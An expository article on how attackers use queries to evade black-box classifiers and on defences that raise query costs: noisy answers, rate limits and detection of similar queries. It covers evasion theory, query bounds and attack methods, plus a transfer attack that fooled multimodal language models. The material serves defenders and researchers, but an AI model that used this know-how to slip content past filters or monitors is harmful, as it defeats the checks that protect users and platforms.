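# Raising attackers' query costs with randomized answers, rate limits and detection of similar queries

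## How does an attacker use queries to evade a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Many classifiers run on a company's servers, where outsiders can send inputs and read the answers but cannot inspect the program. Security researchers call this black-box access. It is enough for evasion, which means getting an input past a classifier meant to stop it. The attacker sends an input, reads the answer, changes the input a little and tries again, until a version gets through that still serves the original purpose. Each input together with its answer is a query. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of inputs where the predicted class changes.

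Many defences try to reshape that boundary so that small changes no longer cross it. Others leave the boundary in place and try to make it harder for an attacker to find a way across. How well this second kind can work depends on how the attacker uses each query.

### The spammer's problem

A spammer can open an account with a webmail provider, send drafts to it and see which ones reach the inbox. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formulated this as a mathematical problem, and *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended it to a wider family of classifiers.

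The spammer has a preferred input, written $x^A$: the message that would sell best, and that the filter blocks. Every departure from it has a cost. The usual cost function is a weighted distance,

$$A(x)=\sum_{d=1}^{D} c_d\,\lvert x_d-x_d^A\rvert ,$$

where $D$ is the number of features (measurable properties of the message, such as how often a word occurs), $x_d$ is the value of feature $d$, and $c_d$ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name hurts a sales pitch more than removing most other words, so its $c_d$ is larger. For images, researchers mostly measure the change by its Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) or by the largest change to any single pixel value ($\ell_\infty$).

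The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost at which any input gets past the classifier. Because a search can only approach the boundary, the attacker's goal is near-optimal evasion, which means using few queries to find an input that passes at a cost of at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the MAC. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the spammer accepts a message that costs up to 10% more than the best possible one.

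This attacker knows the features, can query any combination of feature values, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The classifier does not change during the attack. The attacker lacks only the decision rule and does not need to recover it, because it is enough to find one input that passes and is close to the message they want to send. Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features does estimate the rule. It assumes that the rule is linear, meaning that the classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Nelson and colleagues' algorithms skip this estimation and work on convex-inducing classifiers. These divide inputs into two classes, at least one of which is a convex set, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear classifiers are the simplest case.

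### A search by hand

Suppose a spam filter uses two features, where $x_1$ is the number of mentions of the product's name per hundred words and $x_2$ is the number of exclamation marks per hundred words. The filter blocks a message whenever $3x_1 + x_2 > 13$, but the spammer doesn't know this rule. The spammer would prefer to send the message $(4, 6)$, which is blocked because $3 \cdot 4 + 6 = 18$. Each unit of change in $x_1$ carries a penalty of 2 for the spammer, and each unit of change in $x_2$ carries a penalty of 1.

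The spammer lowers one feature at a time. Each query after the first tests the midpoint between the lowest value the filter has blocked and the highest it has passed.

| Query | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Hidden sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | legitimate |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | legitimate |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 | spam |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6 | 13.5 | spam |
| 5 | 2.25 | 6 | 12.75 | legitimate |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 12 | legitimate |
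| 7 | 4 | 3 | 15 | spam |
| 8 | 4 | 1.5 | 13.5 | spam |
| 9 | 4 | 0.75 | 12.75 | legitimate |

Along the first feature the boundary lies between 2.25 and 2.5, so crossing it costs between 3 and 3.5. Along the second it lies between 0.75 and 1.5, at a cost between 4.5 and 5.25. The spammer should therefore cut back on the product's name and keep the exclamation marks. Mixing the two changes would not help, because against a linear classifier with this kind of cost, changing the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost (here 3/2 against 1/1) reduces the sum most per unit of cost. The message $(2.25, 6)$ costs 3.5 and the true MAC is 10/3, so after nine queries the spammer is within 5% of the optimum. Lowd and Meek's algorithm does the same search more carefully, first finding a message right beside the boundary and then measuring the relative weights from there.

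Real spam filters mostly record only whether a word is present, which makes the search harder. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked each 1,000 times with each of three word lists. Their program started from a legitimate email and moved it step by step towards the spam, keeping only changes that the filter let through. In every setting, the median result had a cost at most 17% above the optimum, and the worst was 50% above it. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000 across settings. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other that could not start because swapping words in the message body revealed no word that mattered.

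### Labels and scores

All nine answers in the table are hard labels, which give only the predicted class. Theorists call a query that returns a hard label a membership query. A score adds a number, such as a class probability or a distance from the boundary, which can help an attacker a great deal. Suppose the filter returned its sum minus the threshold. The message $(4,6)$ would get 5, $(3,6)$ would get 2 and $(4,5)$ would get 4. Subtracting the second and third scores from the first gives the two weights, 3 and 1, so the spammer could compute the smallest change that evades the filter exactly after three queries. In general, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues noted in *Classifier Evasion* that $D+1$ scores are enough to reconstruct a linear classifier.

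Neural networks are harder to attack this way, but they too take far more queries to evade when the attacker sees only labels instead of scores. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They tried to make the network assign each picture to one particular wrong class. The median attack took 11,550 queries with scores for all classes, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone. Later label-only attacks need far fewer. Label-only attacks matter most in practice because many services return no scores. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) treats label-only access as the most limited black-box setting and therefore the most practical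 one.

### Three operations

Searching feature by feature is impractical for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a neural network's decision boundary is curved, so weights measured at one point do not hold at another. Most attacks on image classifiers instead repeat some combination of three operations.

The attacker finds the boundary by binary search, as the spammer did. They blend the original picture with any other picture that already gets the desired answer, and each query halves the interval that contains the boundary.

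Gradient estimation finds a good direction. The gradient of a score is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and at the boundary it points straight across. An attacker with scores can estimate it by adding small random changes $u_i$ to the picture $x$ and comparing the results:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\,u_i ,$$

where $P$ is the probability of the class in question and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. This takes $2n$ queries. With labels alone the same idea works only close to the boundary, because further away every nearby point gets the same label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, average the random directions themselves, counting a direction as positive if the changed picture evades the classifier and as negative if it does not. In the spam example, four queries around $(2.25, 6)$, half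 a unit up and down in each feature, would show that lowering either feature helps. They would not show that the first counts three times as much. That proportion emerges only from many random directions, which is why gradient estimation eats up so many queries. HopSkipJump starts with 100 per estimate and raises the number as it goes on.

The attacker then moves the picture closer to the original in small steps along the boundary. After each step, the attacker checks that the new picture still evades the classifier, and shortens or discards the step if it does not. If the boundary is curved, this method is not generally guaranteed to reach the MAC. Chen and colleagues prove only that, for a smooth boundary and exact gradients, their steps converge to a point where no small move along the boundary immediately brings the picture closer to the original.

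Binary search for the decision boundary and gradient estimation at that boundary both predate attacks on neural networks. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) traces them to attacks on digital watermarks from 1997 onwards, in which the attacker repeatedly queried a detector to remove the hidden mark.

Five attacks recur in tests of query defences:

- NES, short for natural evolution strategies, is the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues. It estimates the gradient from random nearby points and takes small steps along it, with no search for the boundary.
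- Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only labels. It takes small random steps along the boundary and keeps those that still evade, without estimating a gradient.
- HopSkipJump also needs only labels and uses all three operations in turn.
- Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses scores but none of the three operations. It recolours randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps each change that moves the scores the right way.
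- SurFree needs only labels. It tries random directions and uses binary search to get as much as it can out of each promising one, and it spends nothing on gradients.

Researchers disagree about whether estimating the gradient is worth the queries it takes. In ImageNet tests by Chen and colleagues, the median $\ell_2$ distance from the original picture after 1,000 queries was 9.75 for HopSkipJump and 36.86 for Boundary Attack, so estimating a direction clearly helps. Maho and colleagues reply that the picture does not improve while the attacker is collecting an estimate, and SurFree does better with a few hundred to a thousand queries. Newer work has not settled the question. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes one line of attacks that estimates the direction across the boundary and another that avoids doing so to save queries.

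### What a query costs

The attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can make before they run out of money, time or accounts. Money may be the limit where the service charges for each prediction. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that a million queries cost about $2,400 at one provider's 2018 prices. Time may be the limit because services answer slowly or cap the number of requests per minute. Accounts may be the limit if the provider closes them for misuse and requires a phone number or credit card for each new one.

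Queries also differ in how likely they are to get the attacker flagged. Uploading harmless pictures draws little attention, but uploading one that the platform's filter recognizes as forbidden can lead to a suspension. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) counted the queries that would be flagged in five label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with the picture's original class standing in for forbidden content. The share ranged from 50% to 84% across the attacks. This is not surprising, because these attacks work right at the boundary, where about half of all nearby points lie on the side the attacker wants to leave.

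Three kinds of defence try to exhaust the budget sooner:

- A randomized classifier adds noise, so that the same input can get different answers from one query to the next; a binary search may then take a wrong turn, and a gradient estimate needs more samples.
- Rate limits, prices and account bans cap the number of queries or raise the cost of each one.
- Stateful detection stores past queries and compares each new one with them, because all three operations produce long runs of nearly identical inputs; when a new query is too similar to a stored one (a collision), the service refuses to answer or closes the account.

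Researchers usually judge these defences by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that find an input that evades the classifier within the limits on queries and on changes to the original input.

### Attacks that need no queries

An attacker can also search for an evading input without querying the target. They use a substitute model that does a similar task and whose inner workings they can read, compute its gradient directly, and use that to prepare the input. Then they submit the input to the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, a property known as transferability. Under the strict definition in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the input. Noisy answers, query limits and detection of similar queries therefore can't hinder the search. Chen, Carlini and Wagner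 (2019) state in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that their detector cannot catch such attacks, and they propose pairing it with a defence that trains the classifier on evading inputs prepared on other models.

Transfer used to be unreliable when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, but it now works against some of the best-known commercial models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered pictures so that image-describing models would report a different scene. They covered parts of each picture and had an open-source model describe what remained, to find the regions where its description was easiest to change. Then they computed the alterations on a set of substitute models. The success rate against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 93% with no queries to the target during preparation. Probing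 the target raised the best figure to 97%. Both are best cases, so the difference is only a rough guide, but it suggests that this attacker would lose little if the target allowed no probing.

Some attacks use both a substitute model and queries to the target. An attacker without a suitable substitute can train one on labels collected by querying the target, and query defences can interfere with that stage. An attacker who already has a substitute can use its gradients to guide a query attack. Chen and colleagues describe a variant of Boundary Attack that does this and needs significantly fewer queries than the original.

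## How many queries does evasion need in theory?

Suppose theorists have proved an upper bound of 18,000 queries and a lower bound of 1,000 for some family of classifiers. The upper bound means that some method is certain to evade any classifier in the family within 18,000 queries, and the lower bound means that no method can be certain to succeed with fewer than 1,000. A cap above the upper bound gives a provider no protection against an attacker who knows the method, while a cap below the lower bound at least takes away the attacker's certainty. For convex-inducing classifiers, theorists know both bounds fairly well, though they depend heavily on how the attacker measures cost and which of the two classes is convex.

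### When the blocked class is convex

Take a filter whose blocked inputs form the convex set, and an attacker who pays the weighted sum of feature changes defined earlier (an $\ell_1$ cost). The attacker starts with a rough idea of the MAC. They have one message that passes, at a cost $C^-$, so the MAC is no higher than that. They also have some lower cost $C^+$ at which the filter still blocks everything. Because near-optimality is about the ratio of two costs, each step of the binary search tests the geometric mean $\sqrt{C^+C^-}$, which halves the logarithm of the ratio. The number of steps that brings the ratio down to $1+\varepsilon$ is

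$$L=\left\lceil \log_2\frac{\log_2(C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)}\right\rceil .$$

If $C^-$ is 1,000 times $C^+$ and the target is $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is $9.97/0.0144$, or about 694. Halving that ten times brings it below 1, so $L = 10$.

Ten queries would be the whole price if the attacker knew which feature to change. They don't, so they have to search in a set $W$ of directions. For $\ell_1$ cost there are $2D$ of these, each feature up and each feature down, and the attacker never has to test a mixture. The inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond-shaped body whose $2D$ corners each change a single feature. If the filter blocks all the corners and its blocked class is convex, it blocks everything between them too. Nelson and colleagues prove that a method which shares one binary search among all the directions finds a near-optimal input with at most

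$$L+\bigl(2\lceil\sqrt{L}\,\rceil+1\bigr)\,|W|$$

queries. For a filter with 1,000 features, $|W| = 2{,}000$ and $\lceil\sqrt{10}\,\rceil = 4$, so the bound is $10 + 9\cdot 2{,}000 = 18{,}010$.

Tightening the target from 1% to 0.1% adds relatively few queries, raising $L$ to 13 and the bound to 18,013. The number of features matters more, since doubling it roughly doubles the queries. Only features that the attacker is free to change count, so a link that must stay in the message is left out of the search.

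An attacker who has no message that passes the filter can start by testing all directions at rapidly growing costs until a message gets through. If the MAC is 1,000 times the cost that the filter is known to block, this takes four rounds, which adds at most 8,000 queries here.

### Why fewer than $D+1$ queries cannot be enough

In the worst case, every method needs at least $L$ or $D+1$ queries, whichever is larger, which is 1,001 in the example. Nelson and colleagues state the theorem with $D$ instead of $D+1$, but their proof also rules out $D$ queries. The $L$ term is the usual limit on binary search, because a filter can always answer so that at least half of the remaining interval, on the logarithmic scale, is left to search. The $D+1$ term comes from two filters that the attacker cannot tell apart.

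Suppose the attacker has made $D$ queries, and the filter blocked every one with a cost below $C^-$ and passed the rest. One filter that fits these answers blocks everything with a cost below $C^-$, so its MAC is $C^-$.

A second filter can give the same answers while blocking as little as possible. It blocks only the inputs that cost up to $C^+$, the queries that came back blocked, and whatever convexity forces it to block in between. Any $D$ points in $D$ dimensions lie on a flat sheet, just as two points in a plane lie on a line and three points in space lie on a plane. Because a flat sheet cannot enclose anything, the second filter blocks nothing beyond cost $C^+$ on at least one side of it, and an input that costs barely more than $C^+$ gets through.

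The two filters agree on every query so far. Yet any near-optimal input for the second has cost at most $(1+\varepsilon)C^+$, which is less than $C^-$, and the first filter blocks it. No input is therefore near-optimal for both, so if an attacker stops querying here, whatever input they choose will fail to be near-optimal for at least one of the filters.

Queries at or above $C^-$ pass under both filters, so the attacker learns nothing from them, however many it sends. The attacker needs $D+1$ blocked queries that surround the preferred input, and blocked queries are the ones that draw attention. For this reason, Debenedetti and colleagues call a plain count of queries an incomplete measure of cost. They redesigned attacks on image classifiers to make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though in some cases the redesigned attacks made many more queries in total.

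### What the two numbers are worth to a defender

A query cap above 18,010 offers no protection in this model. A cap of 1,000 offers some, but less than it may seem to, because the lower bound of 1,001 queries holds for the convex family as a whole. The provider runs one particular filter, which may be much easier to evade than the hardest one in the family. The bound doesn't guarantee protection for a linear filter, because the two filters in the proof are not linear.

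The attacker may also need less than the theorem assumes. Most of the $D+1$ queries go into proving that no passing message is much closer to what the attacker wanted to send, and a spammer whose message still sells does not need that proof. If the passing message they started with is good enough, they need no queries at all. Attacks on image classifiers can also use fewer queries, although those classifiers are not convex-inducing, so the theorem does not formally cover them. HopSkipJump brings pictures with 150,528 values close to the original within about 1,000 queries, far fewer than $D+1$, and does not have to show that no closer picture exists.

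The theory doesn't determine where the number of queries needed falls between 1,001 and 18,010. The upper bound grows like $\sqrt{L}\,D$ and the lower bound like $D$, and Nelson and colleagues listed the gap among the open problems in *Classifier Evasion*. The gap hardly matters to a defender, since a factor of 18 is small compared with the uncertainty about what the attacker will accept.

Some of the model's assumptions favour the attacker, so 18,010 is not a guarantee in practice either. Some combinations of feature values never occur in real emails, and it is often difficult for the attacker to write a message that produces the others. A defender can also retrain the classifier on the queries it receives, or add noise to its answers.

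### How little hiding the scores adds

An attacker can reconstruct a linear classifier from $D+1$ scores, or 1,001 queries for 1,000 features. If the provider returns only labels, the attacker needs at most 18,010 queries to get within 1% of the best input. Hiding the scores therefore multiplies the number of queries by at most 18. This factor depends on $\varepsilon$ and the starting ratio but hardly on the number of features, so hiding scores helps a provider with a million features about as much as one with a thousand.

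The true factor for linear classifiers is probably closer to ten. Raising a given feature of a linear classifier always moves the verdict in the same direction, so an attacker who knows the directions can leave out half of $W$, and the bound falls to 9,010. Nelson and colleagues infer the directions from the passing message that the attacker already has, and search only towards that message's value of each feature. This can fail, as in the two-feature example of the previous section, where the message $(4.25, 0)$ passes. A search guided by that message would try raising the mentions of the product's name but not lowering them, and it would end at a cost of 5 when the optimum is 10/3. About one extra query per feature, made right beside the boundary, would determine the directions correctly and bring the total to roughly 10,000.

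Labels alone are even enough to recover the whole rule. Nelson and colleagues note that reconstructing a linear classifier's boundary takes as many queries as evading it. For convex-inducing classifiers in general, however, a full reconstruction can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with $D$, so the attacker is much better off looking for one good input.

Hiding scores may still be useful in some cases. On the image classifier of Ilyas and colleagues, it multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200, though only for one early attack method. The factor of 18 is mathematically proven, and a better scheme for using labels cannot make it larger.

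### When the passing class is convex

Anomaly detectors usually pass whatever falls inside a region of normal behaviour, such as a ball, and flag the rest, so the passing class is convex rather than the flagged one. Testing the corners of the diamond is then not enough to show that everything inside it is flagged, because the passing region may touch a face and miss every corner. The passing input that needs the least total change may combine small changes to many features.

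For this case Nelson and colleagues borrowed a randomized method from Bertsimas and Vempala. It uses random walks inside the passing region to find the region's centre, cuts off the half further from the preferred input, and repeats the process in what remains. With $D$ features, it needs about $D$ rounds, about $D$ sample points per round, and about $D^3$ steps of the walk per sample point. The total is about $D^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, or $10^{15}$ for 1,000 features.

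That number is an upper bound based on one method, and a better method can lower it. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (Lee, Sidford and Vempala, 2017) shows how to minimize any convex function over a convex set with about $D^2$ queries, again ignoring logarithmic factors, given a starting point inside the set with some room around it. The attacker's cost is a convex function, so the result applies to evasion. The algorithm needs about $D$ planes that each separate an outside point from the set, and finding each plane takes about $D$ queries. For 1,000 features, the count falls from $10^{15}$ to about a million.

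The number of queries needed may not fall much further. Vempala (2026) proved in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* that minimizing or maximizing a weighted sum of the coordinates over an unknown convex body takes at least about $D^2/\log^2 D$ membership queries. This holds even for randomized methods and for an attacker who needs to know the optimum only to within a factor of two.

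The proof again uses two shapes that are hard to tell apart, here slanted boxes that are identical except that one is three times as long in a single hidden direction. A query distinguishes them only if it lands in the extra length, which requires it to point almost exactly along the hidden direction. Finding that direction takes about $D^2/\log D$ units of information, and each answer supplies at most about $\log D$, even though Vempala lets the answers reveal more than plain labels. The theorem is about a weighted sum, not the distance to a preferred input, so it does not bound evasion directly. Still, it would be surprising if evasion were much easier in general.

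An attacker who doesn't know which of the two classes is convex can simply run both searches.

### When cost is straight-line distance

Switching from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ cost makes little difference if the passing class is convex, and the methods above still work. If the blocked class is convex it makes an enormous difference. Nelson and colleagues prove that every method then needs, in the worst case, at least

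$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{\frac{D-2}{2}}$$

queries, which grows exponentially with the number of features. For a classifier with only 100 features the formula gives these values:

| Accepted cost, relative to the MAC | $\varepsilon$ | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.1 | about $1.9\times10^{37}$ |
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | about $3.2\times10^{12}$ |
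| 2 times | 1 | about 1.3 million |
| 4 times | 3 | about 24 |

The reason is that a ball has no corners. A filter might block a ball around the preferred input with one shallow slice cut off. The lowest-cost input that passes then lies on the flat cut. The attacker can't rule out a cut at a given spot on the surface until they have a blocked query close to it. To rule out cuts that would lower the cost by a factor of 1.1, they need a blocked query within about 25 degrees of every direction. Eight directions are enough for that in the plane, but 100 dimensions require at least $10^{37}$. The $\ell_\infty$ cost leads to a similar obstacle, with a lower bound of about $7\times10^{16}$ queries for 100 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

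Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same contrast for an auditor who wants to establish whether any small change to a given point would alter the answer. For a linear classifier with two features, if the allowed changes form an $\ell_1$ diamond, it is enough to query the point itself and the four corners. If they form a circle, no finite number of queries is enough, because the boundary may cut off a sliver of the circle between any two points that the auditor has tested. The auditor can avoid this problem by tolerating some error. With a tolerance of 10%, it is enough to query the eight corners of a regular octagon that fits between the circle of allowed changes and a circle 10% larger.

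The $10^{37}$ bound is a worst case over all convex blocked regions, derived from the nearly perfect ball with a slice missing. It doesn't measure the strength of any actual filter. Linear classifiers also have convex blocked regions, but an attacker can evade them with few queries under $\ell_2$ cost. The attacker estimates the weights with one line search per feature, as Lowd and Meek did, and then moves the input straight across the boundary. A defender can claim the exponential bound only for a filter whose blocked region is shaped like the sliced ball, and few designers would choose that shape.

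The obstacle also disappears when the attacker accepts a change several times the MAC. At four times the MAC, the formula already gives fewer than the 101 queries that the general lower bound requires. Above $\sqrt{D}$ times the MAC, which is ten times for 100 features, the $2D$ single-feature directions suffice again. An attacker who accepts eleven times the MAC, and starts from the same ratio of 1,000 as before, needs at most 1,407 queries. Whether eleven times the smallest change is acceptable depends on how small that change is. If the smallest change that fools an image classifier is far below what people can see, one eleven times larger may still go unnoticed.

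### Classifiers of any shape

Neural networks generally have no convex class, so theorists have to find lower bounds for them by other means, such as counting information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so an attacker who lacks many bits needs many answers. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), an analysis of attacks on language models, states the general rule that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks. Calculating a lower bound this way also requires knowing how many bits the attacker lacks at the start.

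*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the kind of data, the correct answers and the learning algorithm, but not the particular training examples. Different training sets give different decision boundaries, so the attacker doesn't know which boundary they face. After $q$ queries, they must commit to a rule that assigns a small change to every possible input. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as the best rule of someone who knows the classifier completely.

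Let $s$ be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers against which any single plan succeeds, and let $\kappa$ be the probability of failure that the attacker accepts. With $q$ yes-or-no answers the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different plans. Each works against a share of at most $s$, so together they cover at most $2^q s$, and this must reach $1-\kappa$. Hence

$$q\;\ge\;\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

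Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of the entropy of decision boundaries, meaning how widely the possible boundaries are spread. The bound is close to zero if training nearly always leads to much the same boundary, because one plan then works against most outcomes and $s$ is close to 1. It is high if the outcomes vary so much that each plan works against very few of them. Because the bound is logarithmic, the defender needs a tiny $s$ to guarantee even a modest number of queries. When the best plan works against only one classifier in a million, the formula guarantees just 20 queries (at $\kappa = 0.01$), and a guarantee of 1,000 queries requires a share of about $2^{-1000}$.

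Some learning algorithms do reach such values. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the class of the closest training example, so its boundary in one place depends only on the few examples nearby, and finding it there doesn't help an attacker find it elsewhere. For a simple task with two classes on parallel line segments, Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker who wants a large enough share of the possible errors needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. Against a linear classifier trained on the same data, the attacker needs only a handful of queries, because two binary searches find two points on the boundary, which fix the whole line.

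Their second example is a small neural network that squares its inputs and learns to separate two concentric spheres. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. For a simplified model of the network's errors, they prove that the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the dimension $d$. They expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough, because it takes about that many numbers to describe an ellipsoid.

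They also show that, for a broad class of algorithms, accuracy itself gives some protection. If a classifier errs with probability $\delta$ on ordinary inputs and with probability $\eta$ under the best attack, the attacker needs at least $\log_2\bigl(\eta/(3C\delta)\bigr)$ queries, where $C$ measures how unevenly the errors fall across inputs. Gilmer and colleagues had trained a network on the spheres whose estimated error was $10^{-20}$, while small changes could still fool it on half of all inputs. Even with $C$ at its most favourable value of 1, the formula guarantees only that attacking this network takes at least about 64 queries, which almost any attacker can make.

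A defender might try to raise the entropy deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke describe a procedure that uses randomness to redraw the boundary of any accurate classifier. It guarantees resistance to $k$ queries, but only for changes smaller than roughly the distance between the classes divided by $k\sqrt{d}$. For a picture with $d = 150{,}528$ values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so resistance to 100 queries covers only changes smaller than about 1/39,000 of that distance.

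For the classifiers that companies run, this theory offers more of an explanation than a number. Głuch and Urbanke prove nothing about deep networks. They suspect that linear classifiers, and perhaps neural networks too, are far easier to attack than nearest-neighbour ones, and they conjecture that a number of queries polynomial in $d$ is enough for linear classifiers on natural tasks. Their guarantee also depends on the training set staying secret. An attacker who knows the training set, and knows that the learning algorithm involves no randomness, can rebuild the classifier without any queries. The bound also does not apply to someone trying to get a single message past a filter, because the attacker in their definition must find a plan for all inputs at once. Głuch and Urbanke treat the number of queries needed for one given input as a separate, open question.

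## How much does noise in the answers raise that number in theory?

The 18,010 queries of the previous section are enough only if the filter gives the same answer every time it receives the same message. A provider can break that assumption without moving the decision boundary, by making some of the answers random. How much this hurts the attacker depends on where the randomness enters:

- With independent flips, the filter works out its label and then, with probability $p$, returns the opposite one. It draws afresh for every query.
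- With a fuzzy band, the answers are random only near the decision boundary and fixed everywhere else.
- With a random choice of classifier, the provider trains several classifiers and picks one at random for each query.
- With noise fixed per input, a secret rule (a hash function with a secret key, for instance) determines which inputs get the opposite label. The same input then gets the same answer every time, whether true or false.

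The answer an attacker gets from a spam filter is the filter's actual decision, which the attacker sees by checking whether a message reached the inbox. Any noise the provider adds to confuse attackers therefore also affects how the filter sorts ordinary users' mail.

### Independent flips

A plain binary search doesn't recover from a false answer. In the search by hand, the filter blocked the spammer's third message, $(3,6)$. If it had let that message through by chance, the spammer would have looked for the boundary between 3 and 4, although it lies at 7/3. Later true answers would only have pushed the search back towards 3, and the spammer would have ended with a message that the filter normally blocks. With $p=0.1$, all nine answers in that search are true only 39% of the time. In an attack with 18,010 queries, some answers are practically certain to be false.

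The attacker can send every query $r$ times and believe the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r(1/2-p)^2}$. For an attack of $N$ queries and a total failure probability of $\kappa$, it is enough that

$$r\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(N/\kappa)}{2\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}.$$

With $N=18{,}010$, $\kappa=0.01$ and $p=0.1$, this gives $14.4/0.32$, or about 45 repeats of each query and 810,000 queries in all. The number of repeats per query grows with the logarithm of $N$, so an attack a hundred times as long needs only 14 or 15 more.

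Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of repeats needed here, and adding up the exact probabilities shows that 23 are enough. The attacker saves more by repeating each query only until one label leads the other by seven votes. Each vote of lead multiplies the odds in favour of the leading label by $0.9/0.1=9$, so a lead of seven is wrong about once in 4.8 million cases. The true label's lead grows by 0.8 votes per answer on average, so reaching seven takes 8.75 answers on average. The whole attack then takes about 158,000 queries.

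The table gives the number of noisy answers that replace one noise-free answer in this attack, again for a total failure probability of at most 1%.

| Flip probability | Fixed majority vote | Vote with early stopping, on average | Information limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 23 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 40% | about 580 | 180 | 34 |

The last column comes from information theory. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit. Flipping answers at random with probability $p$ lowers that limit to $1-H(p)$ bits, where $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. For $p=0.1$, the limit is 0.53 bits. A search that gets a full bit from every noise-free answer, such as binary search, therefore needs at least $1/(1-H(p))$ times as many answers when they are noisy, or about 1.9 times as many for $p=0.1$.

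Noisy binary search comes close to this limit. Suppose the boundary lies in one of 1,024 equal intervals along a line, which ten noise-free queries would narrow down to one. The attacker starts by giving each interval a probability of 1/1,024, and always queries the point that has half of the total probability on either side. If the answer points to the left, the attacker multiplies the probability of every interval on the left by 1.8 and of every interval on the right by 0.2. Nine answers out of ten are correct, so the probability of the interval that contains the boundary is multiplied by 1.8 nine times out of ten and by 0.2 the tenth time. Its average gain is 0.53 bits per query, which is exactly $1-H(0.1)$. It needs to gain about ten bits to stand out, which takes about 19 queries, and a few more make the attacker sure of it. Ordinary binary search with majority voting would take nine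 queries at each of its ten steps, or 90 in total, for a 1% risk of failure. Noisy binary search needs fewer because it can recover from a false answer. The intervals on the wrongly rejected side keep a small probability, which later answers can raise again.

Most of the 18,010 queries, though, check that the filter still blocks the message in each of 2,000 directions, and the attacker can't as easily spread the uncertainty about one direction across the others. Even a single check needs five repeats to bring the risk of error below 1%. The early-stopping figure of 8.8 is more realistic for this attack.

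Nine times as many queries is not much protection, given how many mistakes the filter has to make to achieve it. At $p=0.1$, it sends one legitimate message in ten to the spam folder and lets one spam message in ten through. A spammer who doesn't care which recipients get the message could skip the search and send everything ten times.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of noise on model extraction, a related attack that uses queries to build a copy of the classifier. For linear classifiers, an attacker who sees only labels had to spend $0.09 on queries at Amazon's prices when the service answered truthfully, and $3.65 when it flipped labels at random regardless of the input. At $0.0001 per prediction, that is an increase from about 900 queries to about 36,500. The factor of 40 is close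 to the 45 repeats of cautious voting. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that flipping labels with a small constant probability is not an effective defence, which seems right because the attack still cost less than four dollars.

A provider could spare ordinary users by giving false answers only to suspected attackers. In the doctoral dissertation *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) calls this an especially promising direction but sees two dangers. If the provider suspects too many innocent inputs, the classifier gets worse for everyone. An attacker might also deliberately provoke false suspicions to make the provider misclassify legitimate mail.

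### A fuzzy band around the boundary

A filter disrupts ordinary users less if it randomizes its answers only where few of their messages fall. For example, the two-feature filter, with its hidden sum $3x_1+x_2$ and threshold of 13, could pass every message with a sum up to 12, block every message with a sum of 14 or more, and in between block with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1.

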